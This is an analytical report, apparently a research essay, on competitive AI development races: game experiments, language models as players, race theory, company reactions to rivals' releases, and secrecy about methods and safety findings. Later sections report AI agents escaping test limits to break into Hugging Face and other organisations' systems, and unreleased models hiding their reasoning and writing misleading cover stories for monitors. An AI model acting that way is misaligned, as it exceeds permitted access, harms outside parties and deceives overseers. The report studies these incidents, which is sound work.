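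Only a company that won or tied risked a setback, which would affect only that company. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner that had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds, with a maximum of 60%, had a 40% chance of losing everything it had earned in the race.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's choice in a separate gambling task to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. The 338 participants in the analysed sample chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

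The share was higher, at 64%, in the group with a maximum of 10%. But the researchers added that group after seeing the first results. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum of 60%. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

After finding no support for their main hypotheses, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that these participants made from the second round on. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002). That multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would turn an even chance of choosing Unsafe into 65%. The association may not be causal, because each player's earlier choices also influenced the rival.

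The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is much weaker. The estimated effect of position is −0.296 for each step ahead, so being one step behind instead of level raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05. When the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice, the estimate shrinks to −0.238 and the p-value rises to 0.113. The result deserves little confidence because it is borderline and the researchers found it by searching the data after their original hypotheses had failed.

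That estimate also applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Adding the other terms of the same regression gives the effect after each possible round:

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead | Odds of Unsafe when one step behind, relative to level |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 1.34 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 1.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 0.84 |
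| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 0.81 |

After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect of position reverses, and players who are ahead are more likely than those behind to choose Unsafe again. The evidence that a player's own last move changes the effect of position (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the effect itself. Since people chose Unsafe 58% of the time, most decisions probably belong in the bottom two rows. Regressions without these extra terms give a small positive effect of being ahead, which is not significant at the usual level.

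It is hard to tell how position affects behaviour, partly because position results from earlier choices. Unsafe moves carry a player forward, so the players in front include many who prefer Unsafe anyway. An experiment could separate the effect of position from that preference by giving some players a head start at random, as Kassab and Xie did.

The setback rule would limit the lesson for AI even if the effect of position were well established. A player who is certain to lose never faces the setback and earns 1.4 units more in each round by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. That player could therefore choose Unsafe for the extra earnings alone, without any fear of falling behind.

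At a maximum risk of 90%, losing can even be better than winning. Two players who always choose Unsafe for nine rounds tie, and each can expect 6.8 units, from a 10% chance of keeping 68. If one player chooses Safe in the first round only, that player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 units, while the winner can expect 11.8.

AI developers do not get this exemption. A company in second place still faces lawsuits and lost customers if its own system causes serious harm, and it would suffer in a catastrophe whoever caused it. Fernández Domingos and Han list the focus on private risk as a limitation. The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's recklessness than that they become reckless when a rival is ahead. An AI developer that is behind may therefore be more likely to take dangerous risks after learning that the leader has cut corners than after learning that the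 leader is ahead.

### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. Among the seven models tested, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Individual people varied much more than separate runs of the same model did.

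The effect of position was no more consistent in language models than in people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, because a model that often chooses Unsafe gets ahead by doing so. Without any such description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

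They also recalculated the human regression and got almost the same coefficients, including −0.295 for position. Because they used the same data, this checks the original arithmetic but is not evidence that the finding would hold with new participants.

Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. It was not one of the seven models that played, so the test does not establish how well those models understood the game.

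These results are very weak evidence about how companies behave. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any change in position in the race did. An AI company's appetite for risk does not come from one sentence of instructions, and the game has no investors, regulators or victims outside the race. The results are more useful as a warning to researchers who want to replace human participants with language models.

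### What keeps AI followers in the race

In the 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower quits when the market has room for only one firm and the follower cannot overtake the leader. Those conditions do not describe the leading AI developers of 2026. That September, the gap between the top two was shorter than the time a developer typically stays in first place. In the model, a rival that close is at most one step behind, and probably less. Developers also learn about each other's work late, because they mainly see what others release. Both facts favour staying in the race and working hard.

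The chance to imitate a rival is another reason to stay in the race. In Kassab and Xie's game, a firm learns from its rival's research only in rounds when it does research of its own, and players invested more after a round in which they had learned something. A company that stops developing may likewise lose the staff who could understand and copy a rival's advance. Imitation also gives a follower a fairly dependable way to progress, which makes gambling less tempting. In that game, though, both firms learn equally from each other, so the gap does not close. Imitation helps a follower catch up only if copying an advance takes fewer resources than discovering it.

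The revenue from being in second place gives a follower a reason to be careful, and it also affects whether the follower stays in the race. A trailing company with good revenue can fund its research and keep competing for years, whereas a trailing firm in a patent race would be driven out. But revenue also makes stopping affordable. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing keeps earning from the technology it has already built, although its profits shrink if its rival continues.

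Chinese developers, who are much further behind, provide a test of the discouragement effect. They have kept following at a distance of about seven months, where the patent models would predict a sharp drop in effort. They may be competing for customers whom American companies do not serve, or have backers who care about more than profit. Either would mean they are not racing for a single prize.

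Rising costs could still force some developers out if each new generation of models requires more money than a company in third or fourth place can earn from it. Self-improving AI that left room for only one winner would be a bigger change. A follower convinced that a rival had already won would have little reason to keep spending, while one that thought the race was about to be decided, and still saw a small chance of winning, would have a strong reason to gamble.

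## What a rival's success tells others: that it can be done, and that it is dangerous

In the 1983 patent races, every firm knows from the start that the invention is possible, so a rival's progress changes only who is ahead. AI developers, by contrast, may not know whether a training method will work, whether customers will want the product, or whether people can control a system at the next level of capability. A competitor that gets there first gives them evidence on all three questions, and that evidence gives them reasons both to hurry and to stop and check.

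### Good news about feasibility

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, modelled a multi-stage research race in which firms do not know how hard the project is. (The hazard rate is the chance of a discovery per unit of time, not the chance of a disaster.) When a rival completes an early stage, the other firms are less likely to win because they are now behind, but they may also learn that the project is easier than they feared. Choi sums up this second effect as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger.

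A formula from Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Two firms begin by thinking that the first stage is solvable with probability α. If it is, each solves it at a rate H per year. If both would announce a success at once, then after *t* years of silence the probability has fallen to

αe^(−2Ht) ÷ (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

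The formula includes a 2 because each firm learns from its rival's failure as well as its own. Suppose α is 0.5 and H is 0.5, so that a solvable first stage takes each firm two years on average. If neither firm reports success in two years, the probability that the stage is solvable falls to 12%. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) found in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* that firms in this position grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race.

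If one firm now announces that it has solved the first stage, the other learns that the stage is solvable. Assume that the second stage also takes two years on average and that nobody quits. Before the announcement, the follower was 12% sure that the first stage was solvable, so it had a 6% chance of winning the whole race. Afterwards, it has a 50% chance of finishing the first stage before its rival finishes the second and, if it does, a 50% chance of winning from there, or 25% overall. The follower is about four times as likely to win as before, even though it has fallen behind. If it had already been 90% sure that the stage was solvable, the announcement would have cut its chance of winning from 45% to 25%.

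In this example, a rival's success helps the follower if its earlier belief was below H ÷ (H + μ), where μ is the yearly rate of success in the second stage. That limit is 50% here, and it would be 20% if the second stage took only six months. The good news outweighs the bad when the follower had serious doubts and much work remains. Song and Zhao describe the effect in Choi's model as always helpful to the follower, but Choi's own summary leaves open whether it helps or hurts.

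Hussain notes in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* that a follower who would quit in the 1983 model may speed up in Choi's. Hussain also describes a case in which the signal that something could be done was probably false. In 1989, two scientists at the University of Utah announced that a single experiment had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had not verified the result because they were competing with another team. Many laboratories tried to reproduce it, most failed, and research tapered off. An AI benchmark score that is due more to the test set-up than to the model could start a similar rush.

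Choi assumes that firms cannot hide a success. In Song and Zhao's model they can, and a firm announces a first-stage success that comes early but conceals one that comes later, hoping that its rival will give up. Once firms start concealing successes, one firm's success no longer encourages the other.

### Bad news about danger

The same announcement can also be evidence of danger. Suppose a developer reports that a new training method has produced a system so good at breaking into computers that the developer will not release it to everyone. Before the report, a rival thought the method had a 50% chance of working and, if it worked, a 20% chance of producing a hazardous system. The third column of this invented example gives the chance of such a report in each case.

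| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of the report | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method works, system hazardous | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Method works, system safe enough | 40% | 20% | 53% |
| Method does not work | 50% | 2% | 7% |

The last column is the product of the second and third columns, divided by the sum of those products, 15%. The rival's belief that the method works rises from 50% to 93%. Its belief that a working system would be hazardous rises from 20% to 43% (40 ÷ 93).

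What the rival does next depends on how much of the harm it would bear. Suppose that copying the method at once, without extra safety work, costs 2 units, earns 10 if the system is safe enough, and loses the company L if the system is hazardous. The expected gain is 2 − 0.1L before the report and about 3.3 − 0.4L after it. If the company would lose only 2 units in an accident, its expected gain rises from 1.8 to 2.5, so it hurries. If it would lose 10, its expected gain falls from 1 to −0.7, and it does better to wait.

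How much a warning changes a rival's estimate of the danger also depends on the motives the rival sees behind it. If the rival thinks the developer would have issued the same warning about a safe system, perhaps as advertising, both chances in the third column are 60% and the rival's estimate stays at 20%. An action that costs the developer money is harder to dismiss. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2003) models a race in which each firm has private information about how promising the project is and sees whether its rival is still competing. A rival that quits therefore gives the other firm a reason to doubt the project. Similarly, a developer that halts an expensive training run gives others some reason to think it has seen something alarming.

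A rival's success can be reassuring when nothing goes wrong. A developer might start with a 20% estimate that the rival's system is hazardous. If a release with no sign of trouble is 20% likely from a hazardous system and 60% likely from a safe one, seeing such a release would lower that estimate to about 8%. A high score on a capability index may therefore encourage rivals without making them more careful.

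### Google after ChatGPT

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was evidence that people wanted a chatbot like it and that a company could release a flawed one without ruining its reputation. ChatGPT gained more than a million users in five days, despite its frequent mistakes. Three months earlier, Meta had released a chatbot that its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, called boring "because it was made safe". Google learned little from ChatGPT about what language models could do, because it had invented much of the technology. An outside expert, Mark Riedl, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than what Google and Meta had.

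In December 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over OpenAI's chatbot. By 22 December, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) had relayed a New York Times account of the response. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to building AI products, according to 9to5Google. Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten reviews of potential harm.

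*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, gives the fullest account of what happened to safety work. It is based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In December 2022, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, told her team that some products might launch with a fairness score of 80 or 85%, instead of the 99% the team would otherwise want. Child safety still required 100%. In February 2023, nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message that called Google's chatbot, Bard, "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. The next month, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team had written that Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter. Google then opened Bard to the public as an "experiment".

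Gennai disputes part of this. She says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees also thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. An anonymous former employee, the only source for this claim, later told Fox News Digital that Google's risk reviews had shifted their focus from user harm to business risk (Fox Business, *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*).

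Pressure to release products faster existed before ChatGPT. Google engineers had complained for years about slow approvals, and well-known researchers had left to found their own companies. At Microsoft, ethicists and other employees had raised concerns about a planned chatbot months before ChatGPT came out, according to a New York Times article quoted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*. But Google is the clearest case here of a rival's success weakening safety checks, because it lowered its launch standards within weeks of that success and employees linked the two.

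### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model. DeepSeek had reportedly spent only $5.6 million on training its latest models. OpenAI still thought it was ahead. Its chief product officer, Kevin Weil, said that R1 was about where OpenAI had been some months before, as The Hill reports in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. R1 was news because it showed that a follower could get so close to the leader for so little money.

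Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek on 28 January by saying "we will pull up some releases." BGR suggested in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* that he may have meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, DeepSeek affected when OpenAI released a model but not what it built.

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the Financial Times reported on 11 April that OpenAI had cut its safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Faster tests are not always worse, but people involved said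 these were also less thorough and short of resources.

There is little evidence that DeepSeek in particular caused the cut. The Decoder names Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with, and only TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) names DeepSeek. The reports support a link between shorter tests and competition in general. If the pressure came from several close rivals, testing might have shrunk even without R1.

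### OpenAI after Gemini 3

On 1 December 2025, thirteen days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The memo postponed work on advertising and on AI agents that act on their own. The paused projects also included the video app Sora and longer-term work towards human-level AI, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

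Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025), in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*, report that the code red was to last eight weeks, and that OpenAI had declared earlier ones over DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. A person they quote says Altman compares a new competitor to a pandemic that the company must fight before it spreads.

This case also contains something close to Choi's good news. Many people in the industry believed that developers had largely exhausted the gains from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from huge amounts of data. Google said that part of Gemini 3's improvement came from pre-training. Kahn and colleagues also mention rumours that several of OpenAI's large pre-training runs that year had failed to produce better models. A company with that experience would have learned from Gemini 3 that pre-training could still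 improve models.

Kahn points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (2025) that GPT-5.2 existed before the code red, since customers had been testing it for several weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason for its timing. An unnamed source in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* said OpenAI had planned to launch later in December and moved the release up because of competitors. The two accounts disagree about a few days or weeks in the release date.

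None of these reports describes a cut in safety work on GPT-5.2. Simo said the model was better on almost every measure of safety and that OpenAI followed its usual procedures, though this is the company's own account. OpenAI visibly gave up other products, including agents, which may be riskier than an improved chatbot. A company that hurries to catch up can take resources from safety, as Google did in 2022, or from something else.

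### Did others copy the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on restricted terms because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Later that year, OpenAI restricted the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, and Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) traces that summer's caution among leading developers to the Mythos models.

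The order of events fits the idea that rivals took Mythos as a warning, but OpenAI also had evidence from its own model. In August it said it had preliminary evidence that Astra could reach its "critical" level of cyber capability, and it later concluded that Astra had reached it, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to restrict Astra even if Mythos had never existed.

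Siegler lists less flattering explanations for holding models back. Developers may want to shut out competitors, control their spending before they sell shares to the public, or save scarce computing power. The White House was also planning to vet the most advanced models before release, so a restricted launch could have been a way to stay on good terms with the government.

OpenAI's behaviour in the months after April also counts against a strong effect. It released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and its slowdown began only after its own agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's example may still have made it easier for others to sell a powerful model to a few customers first, by showing that a developer could do so and stay in business. Rivals could copy that commercial practice without changing their minds about the danger.

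### The incidents of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. During tests of their hacking skills, the agents had communicated through channels they were not supposed to use, gained access to the internet and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. The tests measured the greatest harm the models could do, so OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have.

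Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations on 23 July. On 30 July it disclosed that a review of past tests had found three cases in which Claude models reached the live internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The timing makes it likely that OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to act. Anthropic held the public lead itself, so it was not reacting to a rival's lead.

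Each step could have another explanation. If both companies used the same outside testing firm, a warning from that firm could have caused the halt, even if nobody had inferred anything from OpenAI's case. Once Anthropic had found its own incidents, it had a direct reason to be careful, whatever had happened at OpenAI. Press attention may explain the disclosure, since three outside organisations were affected and reporters had just learned to ask about such attacks.

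Anthropic's reaction was also narrow. It stopped one kind of test but did not stop development, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI did more, slowing the scaling-up of its models and delaying parts of Astra's development and release. Both reasons it gave, the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, concerned its own systems.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release. The Economist was writing about his plan by 14 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure, so his caution does not look like a simple reaction to it. In September he, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, though their public support does not show that any of their companies slowed.

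Amodei made that call on 12 September, nine days after GPT-6 Astra took the public lead from Anthropic. A company that has just fallen behind would gain if everyone slowed down while it caught up, so the timing invites suspicion. But Altman, whose company was ahead, agreed. Amodei also gave reasons unrelated to rank. In 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, he had thought a slowdown made little sense, but he wrote that current systems provided far more evidence of how they fail. He added that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors.

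Martin attributes the wider change in opinion to the Hugging Face attack, a report by Anthropic on people who had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons, and the cumulative effect of scientists' warnings, and does not list a competitor's higher score among these causes.

### Has a lead alone made anyone slow down?

No episode from 2022 to 2026 clearly shows a developer becoming more careful only because a rival was ahead. After ChatGPT and Gemini 3, the companies that felt threatened hurried, and after R1 a company that was still ahead also hurried. The clearest slowdowns followed visible harm, usually caused by the company's own systems. Anthropic's halt on 23 July is the best evidence that another developer's accident can be enough to cause a slowdown, but that evidence is mainly a three-day gap in dates.

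In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch, after users got it to produce racist statements. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, such public failures made large technology companies nervous about releasing chatbots until ChatGPT came out. That nervousness apparently held them back for years, but a competitor's success ended it within weeks.

These cases are a biased sample. A code red goes to thousands of employees and reaches reporters within days, whereas a decision not to start a risky training run may leave no public trace. So developers could have treated rivals' advances as warnings without outsiders noticing. Capability and harm are also hard to separate, since only a system that is good at hacking can break into another company by itself. A rival's lead could increase caution indirectly, by making the first accident of a new kind more likely.

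Microsoft and Amazon come closest to having slowed down because others were ahead. Siegler reports that the heads of both companies said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier, and he thinks they are pursuing it less vigorously themselves. But both own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit from those companies' success, and Amazon says it is still working towards a frontier model. They seem to have chosen to invest in other developers and sell access to their models, and neither has presented its restraint as a response to danger.

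## What developers keep secret, why, and how rivals respond

When ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3 came out, rivals could try them almost at once but could not see how each developer had trained its model, how long the model had existed before launch, or what had gone wrong in testing.

A developer can hide its methods (training data, computing power, model designs and training techniques), its capabilities (what its best system can do, and therefore the size of its lead) or its safety findings (such as accidents, dangerous abilities and failed safeguards). Many developers hide one of these while advertising another, and each kind of secrecy harms different people.

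| What the developer hides | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | The developer, because rivals find it harder to copy; the public, if imitators would be careless | Followers; outside researchers; writers who want to know whether a company trained on their work |
| Capabilities | The developer, which can surprise rivals and attract less attention from regulators | Rivals planning their own work; governments and network defenders who need time to prepare |
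| Safety findings | The developer, which avoids lawsuits and bad press; the public, where details would help an attacker | Users; rivals that may repeat the accident, and anyone it harms |

A developer that keeps its methods secret preserves its lead, because rivals have to discover them on their own. Hiding what its models can do affects only what rivals believe about the size of that lead. An argument for one kind of secrecy therefore may not support the other.

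Safety findings are the hardest secrets to justify. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found three similar cases. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Anthropic might not have looked. Companies can reasonably withhold attack instructions, but they can usually report that their agents broke out of a test without explaining how to break into the same systems.

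The categories overlap. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers and that the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. People can learn about a danger from that result, but rivals can also learn what a model can now do. Safety methods can help rivals too. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it also made chatbots much better products.

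### How much developers disclose

The most detailed measure of what AI companies make public is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its capabilities and risks; and 36 concern how people use it and how the company supervises that use.

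Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. The researchers collected public information on the other six, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored all the items separately and agreed on 89% of them. Each company could then contest its score.

The average score was 40.69 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The drop from 2024 exaggerates the decline in disclosure, because the researchers had rewritten the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some of the others became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, but now it has to list those it specifically trained for. Only half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. Four of the 13 companies scored were new to the index, and all four were in the bottom half.

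Part of the decline is real, though. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with its documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). AI21 Labs withheld the amount of computing power it used for training, which it had disclosed a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14. Anthropic's fell by 5 and Google's by 6, which the stricter test alone might explain.

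Developers guard their methods most closely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those four, each scored 60% on the risk indicators and 25% on the capability indicators. This is the opposite of the general pattern Wan and colleagues describe, in which companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. The capability indicators require more than test scores, including the code needed to repeat a test. Google scored 20% on risks and xAI scored zero. A rival can learn a fair amount about dangers from OpenAI and Anthropic, at least for models they have released, and almost nothing from xAI.

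Developers that let anyone download their models also keep much of their method secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data.

The AI Index, a yearly survey from Stanford, reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. In *Inside the AI Index*, Lynch (2026) writes that the most capable models are now among the least transparent, and that the largest companies increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. Her evidence includes the drop from 58 to 40, so it is only partly independent confirmation of the other index. According to the full survey, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, such as safety and fairness. A summary by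 UNU, the United Nations University, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose such training details for some of their largest systems.

These indices measure disclosure, so they can't establish why a company stays silent. IBM scored 95 points, the highest in the index's history, and Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread in scores that each company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures. But IBM is a poor comparison for a frontier developer because it estimates that its model cost only about $10 million to build, which gives it less to protect. The most secretive developers made the models that probably used the most computing power. This fits the idea that competition drives secrecy, but large companies also have more reason to fear lawsuits.

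### The gap between internal and released models

The transparency index scored models that companies had released by the spring of 2025, so it did not cover newer systems inside the same companies. The deployment lag is the time between a company having a capability and outsiders being able to see it. Delaney and Acharya (2025) report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that developers keep each major model in-house for months before release. Their example is an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but that OpenAI did not plan to release for months.

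At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, a lag of three months would hide 3.5 points of progress. That is more than the whole public gap of 2 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. If both companies advance steadily at the same rate, the internal lead follows from a simple sum:

internal lead = public lead + leader's lag − follower's lag.

Suppose OpenAI led publicly by 1.7 months and had a release lag of two months, while Anthropic had a lag of five. OpenAI's internal lead would be 1.7 + 2 − 5 = −1.3 months, so Anthropic would be 1.3 months ahead internally. These lags are invented, and the companies do not publish the real ones. A more cautious developer tends to have a longer lag, so public rankings may systematically understate its capability.

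The gap between public and unreleased models appears to have been large by the end of 2026. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

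Some of the employees propose keeping future frontier models for internal use and letting outsiders benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Others would stop training new models altogether. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

Mills's sources are anonymous, and none of them says how large the gap is. Employees who want their company to slow down also have a reason to stress the danger. But public events support part of the account. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. The attack also supports the spokesperson's point,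 since the models harmed another company before any customer could use them.

### Why developers hold things back

The most obvious motive for secrecy is fear of imitation. A rival can copy a published method, but it can also learn from a product without knowing how it works. It sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. A model's step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for distillation, so developers have a reason to show users only a summary of it.

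Selling a model can also help rivals indirectly, because a competitor can use a model that is very good at programming or helping with research to build its own next model. Delaney and Acharya expect this reason for withholding models to grow stronger as AI does more of the work of AI research, because a company with a system that can do this work may earn more by keeping it than by selling it. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that only its staff could use.

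Thieves want the model itself because copying the finished files would save them most of the cost of a frontier training run, which Delaney and Acharya put at close to a billion dollars. The newest internal model is the best target because models are months old by the time they are released. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and obtained details of how its researchers design models. Two years later, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

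The risk of theft is a good reason to guard model files and technical details, but a weak reason to hide test scores or accidents. Developers can even describe their defences in general terms. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index did so, and Wan and colleagues think this weakens security little or not at all.

Legal exposure discourages companies from describing their data and their risks. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and publishing a list of training sources could help other plaintiffs. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing a model's risks could make lawsuits more likely if someone is later harmed. This gives companies less reason to publish bad safety results than high capability scores, which attract customers.

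A developer may also stay quiet to avoid spurring others. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Withholding a model can delay a public demonstration of its abilities only until another company is ready to give a similar one. If Anthropic's aim was to avoid starting a rush, holding Claude back worked for only a few months, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

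Finally, a developer may judge a model unsafe to release, as many of Mills's sources do. That is a reason to limit access, but not to conceal that the model exists or what it did in tests. A company that restricts a model and says nothing about its abilities probably has another motive.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, made the best-known argument that openness can be dangerous. He expects more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term. But he argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that caused delay or limited performance.

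As in the 2013 model, a narrower lead leaves a developer less room for safety. A developer that is five months ahead can spend three months on a safety measure and still be ahead when it finishes. If it publishes its methods and a rival uses them to cut the lead to two months, the developer would lose first place by taking the same measure.

Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and a developer's goals is plausibly good both for people now alive and for future generations. Whether other kinds of openness are good may depend on which group one has in mind. People alive today would lose some benefits if AI arrived later, but someone who counts all future generations equally will care far more about avoiding a disaster than about a delay.

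His argument depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. It could equally use the lead to get further ahead, and if its methods and models are secret, outsiders cannot check which it is doing. The argument also depends on secrecy producing a lead. Leading developers already publish almost nothing about their methods, yet the public gap between the top two in September 2026 was only one to two months. Researchers change employers, and several companies can buy similar chips and reach the same idea independently. Secrecy may still help, because the gap might have been even shorter if everyone had published.

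Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that companies should not build advanced AI in secret, because fewer people would check the system for dangerous flaws, and rivals and governments would be surprised when they learned of it.

Adding reviewers can greatly increase the chance of finding a flaw. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten reviewers have a 65% chance that at least one will notice it, and 50 reviewers have a 99.5% chance. Reviewers inside one company are not independent, since they share tools, assumptions and an employer. Some of Mills's sources fear that executives will choose profit over safety, so noticing a flaw may not be enough if only colleagues hear about it.

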